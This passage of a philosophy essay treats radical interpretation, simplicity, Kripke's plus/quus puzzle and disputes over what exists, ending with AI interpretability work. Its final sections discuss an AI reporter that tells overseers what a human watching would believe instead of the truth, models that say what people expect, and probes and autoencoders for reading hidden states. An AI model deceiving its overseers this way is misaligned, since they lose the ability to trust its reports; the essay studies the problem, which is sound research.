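Schwarz objects that we could just as well stipulate that the correct grammar is the one with the second-most natural meanings, or the least natural. To answer him, Lewis's defenders need cases in which the more natural candidate is plainly the right one. Williams offers Newton's word "mass". Newton's use of it fits both rest mass and relativistic mass, which also includes a body's energy of motion. Physicists now find rest mass more interesting and use "mass" for it, and it seems reasonable to say that Newton was talking about it too. But Hartry Field thought that Newton's word was indeterminate between the two.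 A causal theory of reference could also favor rest mass, if rest mass has effects and relativistic mass does not. So the example gives some reason to think that something breaks the tie, but less reason to think that it is naturalness.

Schwarz also worries that the view allows words to have secret meanings. Suppose he introduces "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Members of the administration form a much more natural class by themselves, so the word might come to mean only them without anybody knowing. Lewis can reply that eligibility is only one consideration, and that an explicit definition counts heavily in favour of the defined meaning. This seems right for "poiu". Still, if eligibility ever outweighs use, speakers must sometimes be wrong about what they mean.

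### Simplicity as evidence about learners

The second answer treats what a speaker means as a result of how he learned his language. If children are slow to give a word a second meaning, as Bontly supposes, most words will have only one. Simplicity is then ordinary evidence, and we can check how good it is. If linguists reviewed words that had once seemed open to both a uniform and a mixed reading, and found that eight out of ten were uniform, that would justify a prior of 0.8 that such a word is uniform.

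Linguists could compile such a record only for words whose rival readings eventually made different predictions. No record can exist for rabbits and rabbit stages, because nobody has ever checked a case. Experiments with children face the same limit. If a child learns a new word for a rabbit and then reaches for another rabbit instead of a loose foot, that is some evidence that she takes the word to be true of whole animals. But whatever she reaches for is also at some stage of its life, so the experiment does not show whether the word is true of stages.

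The relevant kind of simplicity might also differ from the kind philosophers measure. If Endress is right that ease of learning has little to do with formal complexity, the interpreter should ask which meanings are easy for this sort of learner rather than how long her own rules are. Barrios defends a larger role for simplicity in linguistics in *Simple Is Not Easy*. He disagrees with Peter Ludlow, who equates simplicity with ease of use for the theorist, and argues that it is sometimes part of what an empirical hypothesis claims. For instance, a linguist might propose that children prefer grammars with fewer exceptions. This correctly predicts that they will say "goed" for a while.

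Evidence of this sort matters less on Lewis's account of public language. Schwarz explains that Lewis wanted a grammar to describe a community's conventions about when to utter which sentences, and that he thought speakers might share those conventions while following different internal rules. How one child stores the word "rabbit" would then not determine what the word means in her language.

### Simplicity as a convenience

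Quine and Davidson need no link between simplicity and truth, because they think there is no fact about reference for the simpler scheme to get right. It is then unclear what an interpreter is doing when she uses a scheme on which "rabbit" refers to rabbits. She seems to be rejecting the scheme on which it refers to something else, although she regards both as equally good.

Williams finds two replies in Davidson. One treats theories of reference as instruments. An interpreter may use any theory that fits the evidence, and the question of its truth does not arise. Two theories can contradict each other and both be useful, just as two contradictory bedtime stories can both get a child to sleep. Davidson's official reply is that the theories describe different languages. "English" then names a cluster of languages, each with its own scheme of reference, so the theories don't contradict each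 other. Williams objects that something would have to make a word refer to one thing in one of these languages and to a different thing in another. It is hard to see what could, since by Davidson's own account the facts about speakers are the same in both cases. Treating the theories as instruments seems the better reply, and it may be all that Davidson needs.

Another objection is that inscrutability refutes itself. Somebody who says that "London" might equally well refer to an English city or an African volcano seems to rely on the words "city" and "volcano" having definite referents. *Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake?* argues that objections of this kind misdescribe the thesis. Schwarz makes the related point that if "London" is indeterminate, it is just as indeterminate when we use it to say what the word refers to, so "'London' refers to London" is true on every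 acceptable interpretation.

Quine's view of science makes it harder for him to treat simplicity as merely a convenience in choosing between interpretations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the practical advantages of a simple theory are themselves rational grounds for choosing it. If those advantages can justify believing in electrons, he needs another reason to deny that they can justify believing that "gavagai" refers to rabbits. His reason is that even all the physical facts together do not determine what words refer to, a claim Chomsky disputed.

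Convenience also can't explain what an interpreter should do when readings differ in their predictions. If she keeps U after hearing the speaker apply the verb for flashes to ears on three occasions, she will probably be wrong about what the speaker says next, however convenient U is. The three answers therefore differ only when the readings make all the same predictions.

| View of simplicity | What a probability of 0.8 for U could mean | If U and M fit everything equally well |
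| --- | --- | --- |
| part of being correct | doubt about facts not yet in, or about which reading is simpler | the simpler one is correct |
| evidence about learners | learners like this one usually end up with uniform meanings | the estimate stays at 0.8 |
| convenience | a bet that later observations will favor U | neither is the correct one |

### Plus and quus

Kripke's puzzle about "plus" is the most serious challenge to the idea that simplicity is evidence. The rival to addition is called quus. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* defines x quus y as x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose Nadia has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and writes 125. A skeptic suggests that in the past she meant quus by "plus", so she should have written 5 to be consistent with that meaning.

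The obvious reply is that plus is simpler, because quus needs an extra clause. An interpreter could make this precise by giving plus a probability of 0.8 and dividing the remaining 0.2 among versions of quus with higher and higher limits: 0.1 for the first, 0.05 for the second, 0.025 for the third and 0.025 for all the others together. If Nadia then adds numbers beyond the first three limits in the normal way, and hasn't changed what she means, the probability of plus rises to 0.8 / 0.825, or about 0.97. Versions with limits beyond anything Nadia could reach in her lifetime keep some probability, but the interpreter can make it as small as she likes.

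Kripke thinks this misses the point. A course handout, *The paradox and the solution* (2020), explains his answer with the example of electrons. We can't observe electrons directly, so we choose the hypothesis about them that gives the simplest explanations. A being who could observe them would not need simplicity. But the skeptic claims that even such a being, looking through Nadia's whole mental history, would find no fact about whether she meant plus or quus. We can use simplicity to choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but not to work out what the fact is, so the interpreter who reached 0.97 still has to say what fact her confidence is about.

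This is a good objection to treating simplicity only as evidence. Anyone who does so needs an account of meaning that doesn't mention simplicity, such as one based on Nadia's dispositions. Her actual dispositions don't cover very large sums, since, as Lewis remarks, somebody faced with a huge sum might put the homework aside and complain that it is too hard. Sud describes a way to fix this by appealing to what speakers would say if they were perfectly rational and had the resources to produce any sentence. But a perfectly rational Nadia who meant quus would answer 5. To say that the idealized Nadia would answer 125, we have to assume that she means plus, or find some other reason to extend her habits that way.

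Lewis has a better reply, because he can say what the fact is. Nadia meant whatever the best interpretation of her attributes to her, and simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation best. Even a being who saw everything would have to apply this standard. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so if nothing in Nadia's life favors either function, "Addition can win by default." She could still mean quus, but she would have to do something to bring that about, such as deciding to adopt it to tease philosophers. Lewis admits that his solution depends on adding being more natural than quadding, whether or not anyone has a short word for either.

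Nadia probably also accepts general laws, such as that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). Quus breaks this law. If a, b and c are 50, 10 and 1, the left side is 60 quus 1, which is 5, and the right side is 50 quus 11, which is 61. The skeptic can save the law by taking "always" to cover only numbers of 28 or less, but he then has to reinterpret everything else Nadia says about all numbers. One reinterpretation requires others, as it did when Quine reinterpreted "same". These extra changes give an interpreter more reason to prefer plus, although they don't answer Kripke's question about what makes plus correct.

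If simplicity is only a convenience, we have little left to disagree with the skeptic about. According to the handout, an instrumentalist, who judges theories only by their usefulness, holds nearly the same view of reality as the skeptic. Quine and Davidson might accept this for the reference of single words. It is harder to accept for "68 + 57 = 125", because the whole sentence is true on one reading and false on the other.

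### Interpreters who start from different places

Two reasonable people might begin with different priors. Suppose Tomas has mostly studied languages in which all nouns behave alike, and gives the mixed reading a probability of 0.01. Ines has worked on languages with one construction for having body parts and another for having possessions, so she expects words like "ear" to be unusual and gives the mixed reading a probability of 0.5. The table shows how their probabilities change as they gather independent observations that are each ten times as likely on the mixed reading as on its rival.

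| Probability of the mixed reading | At first | After one | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomas | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Ines | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

They don't have to wait for three observations. Ines can tell Tomas about the languages she has studied, and he can ask whether their special constructions ever showed that a noun was true of momentary things, or perhaps only that people don't sell their ears. Sober argues that appeals to parsimony always depend on this sort of local background knowledge. If Ines and Tomas disagree about whether an observation is ten times likelier on the mixed reading, they can investigate that with other speakers. Evidence could change the view of anyone who didn't start with a probability of exactly 0.

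Evidence about brains could count in the same way. A scanner might show that the speaker's brain opens a record for each rabbit he meets, keeps it open while the rabbit is behind a bush, and adds to it when the rabbit comes out again. It might also show that the brain keeps lasting records for ears. If these findings are three times as likely on the uniform reading as on its rival, they would raise an interpreter's probability for the uniform reading from 0.8 to about 0.92.

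The same scan would not help if the dispute were between rabbits and rabbit stages. An interpreter who favors stages needs the speaker to track which stages belong together, and keeping one lasting record for each rabbit is a good way to do that. She and an interpreter who favors rabbits would also expect the same of his eyesight, since he has to follow a moving animal on either reading, and of the way he learned the word. Tomas and Ines could still look for a sentence on which the two readings differ, as Williams did with statues and lumps of clay.

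If two interpreters find nothing in what a speaker says that favors one of their readings over the other, what they can still discuss depends on why they think simplicity matters. On Lewis's view, they can go on arguing about which reading is simpler, and one of them may be wrong about what the speaker means. If simplicity is evidence about learners, each can ask for the other's evidence, but they can't learn from past cases how often words turn out to be true of stages of objects rather than whole objects. On Davidson's view, each can use the other's reading to predict what the speaker will say, and there is no further fact about which reading is right.

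## Disputes between speakers about which objects exist

When two people disagree about what exists, each has to interpret the other. Suppose Uma believes that any two things make up a third, so that there is an object consisting of her kitchen table and the moon. Philosophers call this view mereological universalism, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. Neil is a mereological nihilist, who believes that nothing has parts. He accepts that there are particles, and that some of them are "arranged tablewise", but he denies that there are tables. Olga, who has never studied philosophy, believes in tables but not in an object made up of a table and the moon.

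An interpreter would normally presume that three fluent speakers of English mean the same things by their words. But in that case at least two of them are wrong, and if Neil is right, Olga is mistaken every time she reports seeing a table. The principle of charity is therefore a reason to think they might mean different things.

Uma and Neil seem to mean the same thing by "table". Sider (2009) points out in *Ontological Realism* that philosophers like them agree about what a thing would have to be like to count as a table, but disagree about whether anything is like that. They also disagree about sentences that don't contain the word. In a world with exactly two particles, Uma accepts "There are at least three things", because she counts the pair as a further object, and Neil rejects it. (With n particles, Uma counts 2ⁿ − 1 objects.) In logical notation, the sentence contains only "there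 is", "and", "not" and "is the same as". If Uma and Neil mean different things by the sentence, they presumably mean different things by "there is".

### Reading everyone as right

Eli Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, argues that disputes about which objects exist are merely verbal. He starts with an acquaintance who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If everybody in a community talked as she does, we would say that their word "cup" covers glasses and that "A glass is a cup" is true in their language, rather than conclude that they all make the same strange mistake about glasses.

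Two kinds of charity support this reading. People's reports of what they perceive are generally accurate, especially when the whole community accepts them. People also understand their own words well enough to avoid simple conceptual mistakes. If "cup" meant in that community what it means in ours, its members would constantly misreport what they perceive and make simple conceptual mistakes.

A further kind of charity prevents the argument from making every disagreement verbal. Suppose a table holds eighteen rows of seven coins, and somebody says there are 146. He would take this back if he counted them, so a charitable interpreter should say that he was wrong and would be right to correct himself. For a dispute to be verbal, Hirsch also requires that each side can find a plausible interpretation on which the other speaks truly. He sees no way to do this for disputes about whether God exists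 or whether there is life on other planets.

Hirsch's main example concerns how objects last through time, but Hirsch and Warren, in *Quantifier Variance*, apply the same reasoning to universalists and nihilists. Uma, a universalist, can take "there is" to cover only things without parts when Neil, a nihilist, says it, and only ordinary bodies when Olga does. These restrictions are permanent, unlike the one we understand when somebody looks in the fridge and says "There is no beer". Neil cannot interpret Uma by restricting his own "there is", since she accepts more objects than he does, but he can replace her talk of one composite thing with talk of many particles.

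| Sentence | Uma's reading | Neil's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil: "There are no tables" | Nothing without parts is a table | as it stands |
| Olga: "There is a table" | Some ordinary body is a table | Some particles are arranged tablewise |
| Olga: "Nothing is made up of a table and the moon" | No ordinary body is made up of a table and the moon | No particles arranged as one ordinary body are also arranged as a table and a moon |
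| Uma: "Something is made up of a table and the moon" | as it stands | Some particles are arranged tablewise and others moonwise |

All four sentences are true on these readings. Sider calls such translations "hostile", because the people whose words they translate would reject them. Two people arguing about whether geese live by "the bank" will stop once one of them says "river bank". But Uma will keep arguing, because she means that there is a further object besides the particles, and Neil's version leaves that object out. Sider concedes that this doesn't refute Hirsch, who never said the disputants could tell they were talking past each other.

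Neil has another difficulty if he wants an interpretation that assigns references to names. If Uma calls her table "Tilly", Neil has to say what the name refers to, but he doesn't believe in the table. Hirsch and Warren reply that a nihilist who accepts sets can give a complete, though complicated, theory of reference for the universalist's language. He might take "Tilly" to refer to a set of particles. Eklund (2021), in *Collapse and the Varieties of Quantifier Variance*, objects that this makes sense of Uma's language only by treating her as talking about things Neil already believed in. That seems right, but it is a problem only for someone who wants to say that Uma's language covers more objects than Neil's. An interpreter who wants to know when Uma's sentences are true can still take her names to refer to sets.

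Hirsch's second conclusion favors Olga. If the only question is which language people are speaking, then speakers of plain English are speaking Olga's, because the things they ordinarily say are true in her language. So Uma and Neil are both wrong if they mean to speak English. Hirsch leaves open whether a lone philosopher surrounded by English speakers has a private language in which his claims are true. Hirsch and Warren go further and say that we should interpret philosophers on their own terms if they depart far enough from ordinary usage and refuse to defer to other speakers.

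Hirsch's argument is weakest on what Olga would say after more thought. He assumes that everyone in the dispute has heard all the arguments and will not change their mind. Uma and Neil may have reached that stage, but Olga hasn't. Uma could ask her why four legs and a top make up something when a table and the moon do not, and Olga might come to agree with Uma. If most people did, and stuck to it, charity toward their corrections would support Uma's view of what they meant all along. Hirsch replies that ordinary speakers will find such arguments perplexing, and will sometimes accept a general principle before they see what follows from it. He thinks it more plausible that they are wrong about a tricky generalization than about nearly everything they see. This reply works well against Neil, whose view makes Olga wrong about tables, but less well against Uma, who agrees with Olga about tables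 and disagrees only about objects that Olga has probably never considered.

### Whether a better meaning can outweigh charity

In *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese*, Sider (2014) summarizes his reply. He argues that one possible meaning of "there is" fits the structure of the world better than the others, that natural meanings are easier to refer to, as Lewis thought about predicates, and that in this case the advantage is large enough to outweigh charity. If he is right, Uma, Neil and Olga all mean the same thing by "there is", so they really disagree and at least two of them are wrong.

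Hirsch accepts that naturalness sometimes matters. It may explain why "plus" means addition even for sums too hard for anyone to judge. But speakers have no opinions about those sums for a charitable interpretation to preserve. Where speakers do have opinions, he thinks charity regularly outweighs naturalness. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael knows how whales differ biologically from other sea creatures and still insists that a whale is a fish. If a whole community agreed with him, "fish" in their language would cover whales, although a class without them is more natural. Ordinary words such as "game" also stand for quite unnatural properties.

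He also objects to extending Lewis's idea to "there is". In any language, it is trivially true that "everything" refers to everything. Uma, Neil and Olga can each say this about their own word, so each will conclude that their own language has the best meaning. Sider answers that he takes fitting the world's structure as a basic notion and explains it through its connections with other notions, such as similarity. He does not define the best meaning as the one that covers everything there is. This avoids the triviality, but it gives an interpreter no independent way to find out which of the three meanings is best.

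Hirsch's argument is stronger, at least in Olga's case. Her reports of tables are about as simple and widely accepted as reports can be, and if charity does not favor interpreting them as true, it is hard to see which reports it would favor. Sider now seems to agree. In *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance*, Sider (2023) says it would be a mistake to interpret ordinary speakers as saying something false when they say "There are chairs", even though he thinks that, in the best sense of "there is", nothing has parts.

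### A language for asking the question

Sider can concede this because, if English doesn't have the best meaning of "there is", philosophers can stipulate that the phrase has that meaning in their discussions. Sider calls the resulting language Ontologese. Uma and Neil could then agree that Olga speaks truly in English, and go on disagreeing in Ontologese about whether there are tables.

Hirsch replies that nobody can speak a language just by intending to. In a passage that Sider quotes, he imagines someone who moves to Israel, announces that he will speak the world's oldest language, and then talks in what sounds exactly like Hebrew. We would say that he is speaking Hebrew, not that he is speaking Sumerian badly. Similarly, if Uma and Neil enter a room with a sign telling them to speak the best language, but talk just as they did before, they are probably still speaking two different languages.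 Hirsch also denies that speakers can stop charity from applying to what they say. A religious community could not stipulate that interpreters must be more charitable to its prayers than to its shopping lists.

Sider answers that Ontologese differs from English only in the meaning of "there is" and related words, so its speakers already know the grammar and nearly all of the vocabulary. He thinks people can also set aside part of their usage for a particular purpose. Suppose we ordinarily use "simultaneous" so that two events that are each simultaneous with a third must be simultaneous with each other. Physicists who wanted to know whether time works that way could agree to ignore this rule and use the word for whatever relation in nature comes closest. Scientists often introduce theoretical terms this way, and charity toward everyday opinion has little influence on what such terms mean.

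Hirsch also argued that the instruction "Speak the language that fits the world's structure" will mean different things to different people.

1. Nothing is made up of a table and the moon.
2. So its being the case that something is made up of a table and the moon is no part of the world's structure.
3. "Something is made up of a table and the moon" is true in Uma's language. If her language fitted the world's structure, its being the case that something is made up of a table and the moon would be part of that structure.
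4. So Uma's language does not fit the world's structure.

If this works, Olga can rule out Uma's language as a candidate for Ontologese without doing any metaphysics, and Uma can no doubt rule out Olga's the same way. Sider replies that the words "something is made up of a table and the moon" change meaning between steps 2 and 3. In step 2, they mean what Olga would mean by them. Step 3 is true only if they mean what they would in a language that fits the world. Olga can therefore accept that there is no such object, in her sense, and still wonder whether Uma's language is the better one.

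The reply depends on "fits the world's structure" having one meaning for everyone in the dispute. Sider thinks it does, because the phrase is another theoretical term, but only if there is such a notion for it to pick out. He calls this "A big if!" *Sider's Ontologese Introduction Instructions* (2018) argues that the stipulation cannot get people to speak Ontologese if their existing language is too different from it, as English might be. Hirsch and Warren offer a dilemma. If claims about what exists "in reality" have clear truth conditions, an interpreter can again find a reading for each philosopher on which he speaks truly. If they don't, that is already a reason to be suspicious of the dispute.

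The first half of this dilemma seems hasty. When physicists disagree about a theoretical term, interpreters don't usually give each of them a private meaning, because the physicists are trying to refer to the same thing and would defer to evidence about it. Uma and Neil may also be trying to refer to the same thing, but they don't agree on any evidence that would make either of them back down.

### The collapse argument

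Another objection is that Uma and Neil cannot mean different things by "there is" as long as both follow the two usual rules for reasoning with it.

- Introduction: from "F(a)", infer "∃x F(x)", which means that something is F.
- Elimination: if a conclusion that doesn't mention a follows from "F(a)", without any other assumptions about a, then it also follows from "∃x F(x)".

We put both meanings into a single language, writing ∃ᵁ for Uma's "there is" and ∃ᴺ for Neil's. We suppose that both obey the two rules and that "Table" means the same throughout.

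1. Assume ∃ᵁx Table(x).
2. Let a be a new name for such a thing, so that Table(a).
3. By the introduction rule for ∃ᴺ, ∃ᴺx Table(x).
4. Line 3 doesn't mention a. So by the elimination rule for ∃ᵁ, it follows from line 1 alone.

Swapping the two symbols gives a proof in the other direction, and the same reasoning works for any predicate in place of "Table". So whenever one of them can truly say that there is an F, the other can too. But this contradicts the assumption that Uma spoke truly when she said that there are tables and Neil spoke truly when he said that there are none. Rossberg (2008), among others, argues that Hirsch's view leads to inconsistency.

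Hirsch and Warren reply that the argument confuses using a sentence with talking about it. In a language just like English except that "dogs" means sharks, "Dogs live in the water" is true. We can admit this without admitting that dogs live in the water. Neil can likewise admit that "Tilly is a table" is true in Uma's language without saying in his own language that Tilly is a table, so he lacks the premise he would need to infer that something is a table.

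This is correct about two separate languages, but the proof above uses one combined language. Eklund thinks it natural, though not obviously true, that if two meanings are possible, then one language could contain words for both. It is better to accept the combined language but deny that both symbols obey the rules in it. Neil has always applied the introduction rule to names in his own language, which refer to single particles. The name a comes from Uma's language. For Neil, it works at best like a plural expression for the many particles arranged tablewise, and the rule doesn't apply to plural expressions. "The guests surrounded the house" doesn't imply that some one thing surrounded the house. So line 3 doesn't follow from line 2.

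Sider defends a reply of this kind on Hirsch's behalf. He is responding to the philosopher Cian Dorr, whose version of the argument doesn't need a combined language. Dorr supposes that all the languages share a set of concepts, such as the concept of being a chair. U(chair) stands for what Uma means by "Something is a chair", and N(chair) for what Neil means by it.

1. By the introduction rule, being a chair entails being such that N(chair) is true.
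2. So by the elimination rule for Uma's "something", U(chair) entails N(chair).

Sider says that Neil should reject the first step. Particles are arranged chairwise, yet N(chair) is false, so the concept of being a chair does not guarantee that N(chair) is true. Neil's habits of reasoning don't commit him to the first step either. When he accepts "a is F", he is disposed to infer "Something is F", but he never accepts "a is a chair".

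A problem with this reply is that only Uma's "there is" obeys the rules for the whole shared vocabulary, so Neil's looks like a restricted version of hers. Sider answers that Uma's word might be privileged in logic without being the right one for asking what really exists. The problem matters less to an interpreter. Eklund distinguishes the claim that there are languages in which Uma's and Neil's sentences are both true from the stronger claim that "there is" expresses a genuine, unrestricted notion of existence in both. The collapse argument counts mainly against the stronger claim, and Hirsch's charitable readings require only the weaker one.

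### What counting kinds would recommend

A preference for few kinds of things favors Neil's view that the world contains particles and nothing made of them. Sider notes that philosophers who debate what exists use simplicity this way, much as scientists do, and that few of these philosophers pay attention to how people ordinarily use sentences like "Chairs exist".

If we applied the same preference to interpreting Olga, we would read "There is a table" as "Some particles are arranged tablewise". This reading makes her sentence true, so charity alone doesn't rule it out. But it replaces a word for one thing with a phrase for many, and the replacements become more elaborate as she says more. To reinterpret "Most computers are fast", we need a way to compare the number of fast groups of particles arranged computerwise with the number of slow ones. Olga also counts the table as one thing, and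 she infers from the table's being in the kitchen that something is in the kitchen. The ordinary reading explains both with a single rule for "there is".

The number of kinds also depends on who is counting. Neil translates all of Uma's sentences into sentences about particles, so he counts only one kind of thing that her true sentences require. When Uma describes her own commitments, she includes tables, moons and everything they make up. An interpreter can't use the preference for fewer kinds to decide which meaning of "there is" to attribute to a speaker if she has to choose a meaning for herself before she can count the kinds.

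She might instead look for the simplest boundary. "Always" and "never" are both simpler answers than Olga's about when things make up something further. Some philosophers hold that the true answer cannot be very complicated or arbitrary, though Hirsch rejects this principle if it threatens common sense. But even if the principle is true of the world, Olga may not follow it when she talks. Interpreting her answer as "never" would make her wrong to say that there are tables, and interpreting it as "always" would make her wrong to deny that the table and the moon make up a further object.

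Sider separates the question of which objects exist from the question of what speakers mean. He defends an ontology with no composite objects and calls ordinary language extravagant, which he says is especially obvious to parents. A child asks what an agreement is, and the parent answers that it is what you make when you agree with someone. Someone who doesn't want to believe in agreements has a reason to look for another way to describe what people do when they agree, but the parent's answer is still a good guide to how English speakers use the word.

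## Interpreting AI models whose categories are unknown

Uma, Neil and Olga disagree about tables, but they grew up among the same tables and see them with the same kind of eyes. An interpreter can't assume that she shares such experience and senses with an AI language model, a program that learns to continue text and may sort the world into categories no human uses. But she does have the advantage of being able to inspect everything that happens inside the model.

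### What access to the inside adds

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) applies radical interpretation to AI systems to find their propositional attitudes, such as what they believe, want or suppose. A list of a system's active concepts isn't enough to identify these attitudes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

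Davidson's interpreter starts from what a speaker says and does, and Lewis's from all the physical facts about the speaker. Chalmers adds computational interpretation, which starts from the algorithm a system is running and the states it is in. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, its inputs and outputs, its training history, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The interpreter may also need facts about the system's surroundings, since what "water" refers to may depend on which liquid the speaker has dealt with.

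Researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI model, whereas Lewis knew that nobody would ever have all the physical facts about Karl. Researchers can also run the same conversation twice, change one number the second time, and see what difference it makes. Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they arise. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

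To write such a log, an interpreter needs a principle for deciding what an internal state represents. Chalmers finds two kinds in the philosophical literature. One appeals to information, as Fodor did. The other appeals to use, so that a state represents cats if it leads to behavior directed at cats. Researchers can test for both by checking what activates part of a network and what the network does when they amplify that part. But information doesn't distinguish cats from cat stages, and neither does use, because any behavior directed at one is also directed at the other. An interpreter with full access to a model's wiring therefore still faces the "gavagai" problem.

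### Inferring goals from behavior

An older result shows that behavior alone settles little about what a person wants, even for an observer who favors simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the person's goals. The observer must at the same time infer how the person chooses actions to pursue those goals.

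- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, for how much the person wants it.
- A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, which says what to do in every situation.

A planner p and a reward function R fit a person when p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows. Any reward function can be made to fit, because we can always choose a planner that produces π from it. This is much like Davidson's problem with the speaker who calls emeralds "blue".

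Suppose we know everything Petra would ever do. Here are four pairs that fit her.

| What Petra wants | How she plans |
| --- | --- |
| nothing, so every action scores 0 | she acts as she does whatever she wants |
| exactly what she does, so each action she takes scores 1 and the others 0 | she picks the action with the highest immediate score |
| anything but what she does, so each action she takes scores −1 and the others 0 | she picks the action with the lowest immediate score |
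| ordinary things, such as food and company | she pursues them fairly well, with the usual human biases |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity favors the first three, though one might expect it to rule them out. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits Petra. A program that outputs this pair needs only a little more code to apply p to R, which gives π.
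2. A little more code turns π into any of the three absurd pairs.
3. So each absurd pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

The ordinary pair is probably longer, because it has to specify exactly how Petra's biases affect her choices. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant large number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose describing π takes a million bits, each absurd pair adds 100, and the details of Petra's biases add 5,000. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, each absurd pair starts out 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the ordinary one.

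Another pair reverses both parts of the ordinary one, so that Petra hates food and company and her planner aims at the opposite of whatever she wants. The reversal takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether she likes food or hates it.

The claim that the ordinary pair is longer is a conjecture and may be false. If Petra's brain stores what she wants separately from how she plans, the shortest program for her behavior might do the same, and the ordinary pair would then be about as short as the absurd ones. But it would only tie with them and with the reversed pair. The result also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could have a one-symbol name for the ordinary pair, much as Crazy Cate had short words for rearranged properties.

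Lewis's interpreter can also exclude these pairs because she must give Karl desires that provide good reasons for what he does. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. It is less clear which assumptions to make about a system that learned by predicting text.

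*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a model's many responses about a case as signs of one underlying belief. For the best models, the answer to a single question about how probable something is has over 90% of the predictive performance of an estimate based on all the other responses. Weak models' stated probabilities summarize their other responses much less well, and their underlying beliefs are less coherently related to their actions. So the charitable assumption that one belief underlies many responses seems to suit capable models better than weak ones. A model that consistently said what people expected to hear could also do well on this test, so coherence doesn't show that a model is honest.

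### Getting a model to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answers. At least two very different reporters would pass this training.

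- The direct translator works out where the diamond is, according to the predictor's internal states, and reports that.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show an old recording. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the training answers contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them perfectly. An interpreter therefore has two readings of the reporter's "yes", much as Kripke's skeptic had two readings of "plus".

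Preferring the simpler reporter might make things worse by favoring the human simulator over the direct translator. The predictor may represent the room by what is at each point in space, without any category for diamonds, and the direct translator has to turn this into an answer about a diamond. The human simulator needs only the video and a model of how people think. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state, on the ground that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. But a reporter could use the state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations that a person would consider compatible with the video. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state but give us no information about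 it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalized the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proving that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI system reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and developers ask it whether the sun was shining, which they can't check. It might give its best guess or the answer they would judge to be true. The theorem doesn't rule out that such training could usually produce honest agents, and it doesn't cover strategies that examine an agent's internal states.

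Other researchers have examined those states directly. A probe is a small program trained to predict some fact, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers inside a network. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that probes on so-called quirky models could recover correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong. Other groups trained separate decoders to interpret a model's internal states, while *Split Personality Training* gives the model an extra persona that reports on them. The results with quirky models are good evidence that a model can contain information that its outputs don't show. But researchers need examples whose answers they already know to train a probe, so when nobody knows the answers, they face the same difficulty as the diamond's owner.

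Probes also depend on categories that the experimenter chooses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses separate probes to estimate an agent's beliefs about where it is in a small grid world, whether it has the key, and what state the door is in. Suppose the model had one category for each combination, such as "has the key and the door is closed". The probes for the key and the door could still succeed, because each combination specifies both. Their success would show that the model contained the information, but not which categories it used.

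### Units that respond to several things

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for an input. Researchers treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a bridge.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features rather than one. A neuron that is active for both cats and legal contracts resembles the ambiguous word "bank". A neuron doesn't draw inferences, but an interpreter can check whether later layers respond differently to its activity depending on which other neurons are active.

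Researchers try to remove this ambiguity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then reconstructs the original activations from the list. Each position in the list is a latent, and the whole set is the autoencoder's dictionary. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using too many latents at once. Chalmers describes an autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents and only around 100 active at a time. One latent became active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, though other bridges can also activate it. When researchers amplified this latent, the model's responses kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge.

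The designers hope the penalty will produce latents with one meaning each, so they have built something close to the univocality presumption into the tool. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity among latents, so this doesn't always work. Even if every latent had one meaning, that would be only weak evidence that the network itself used such units.

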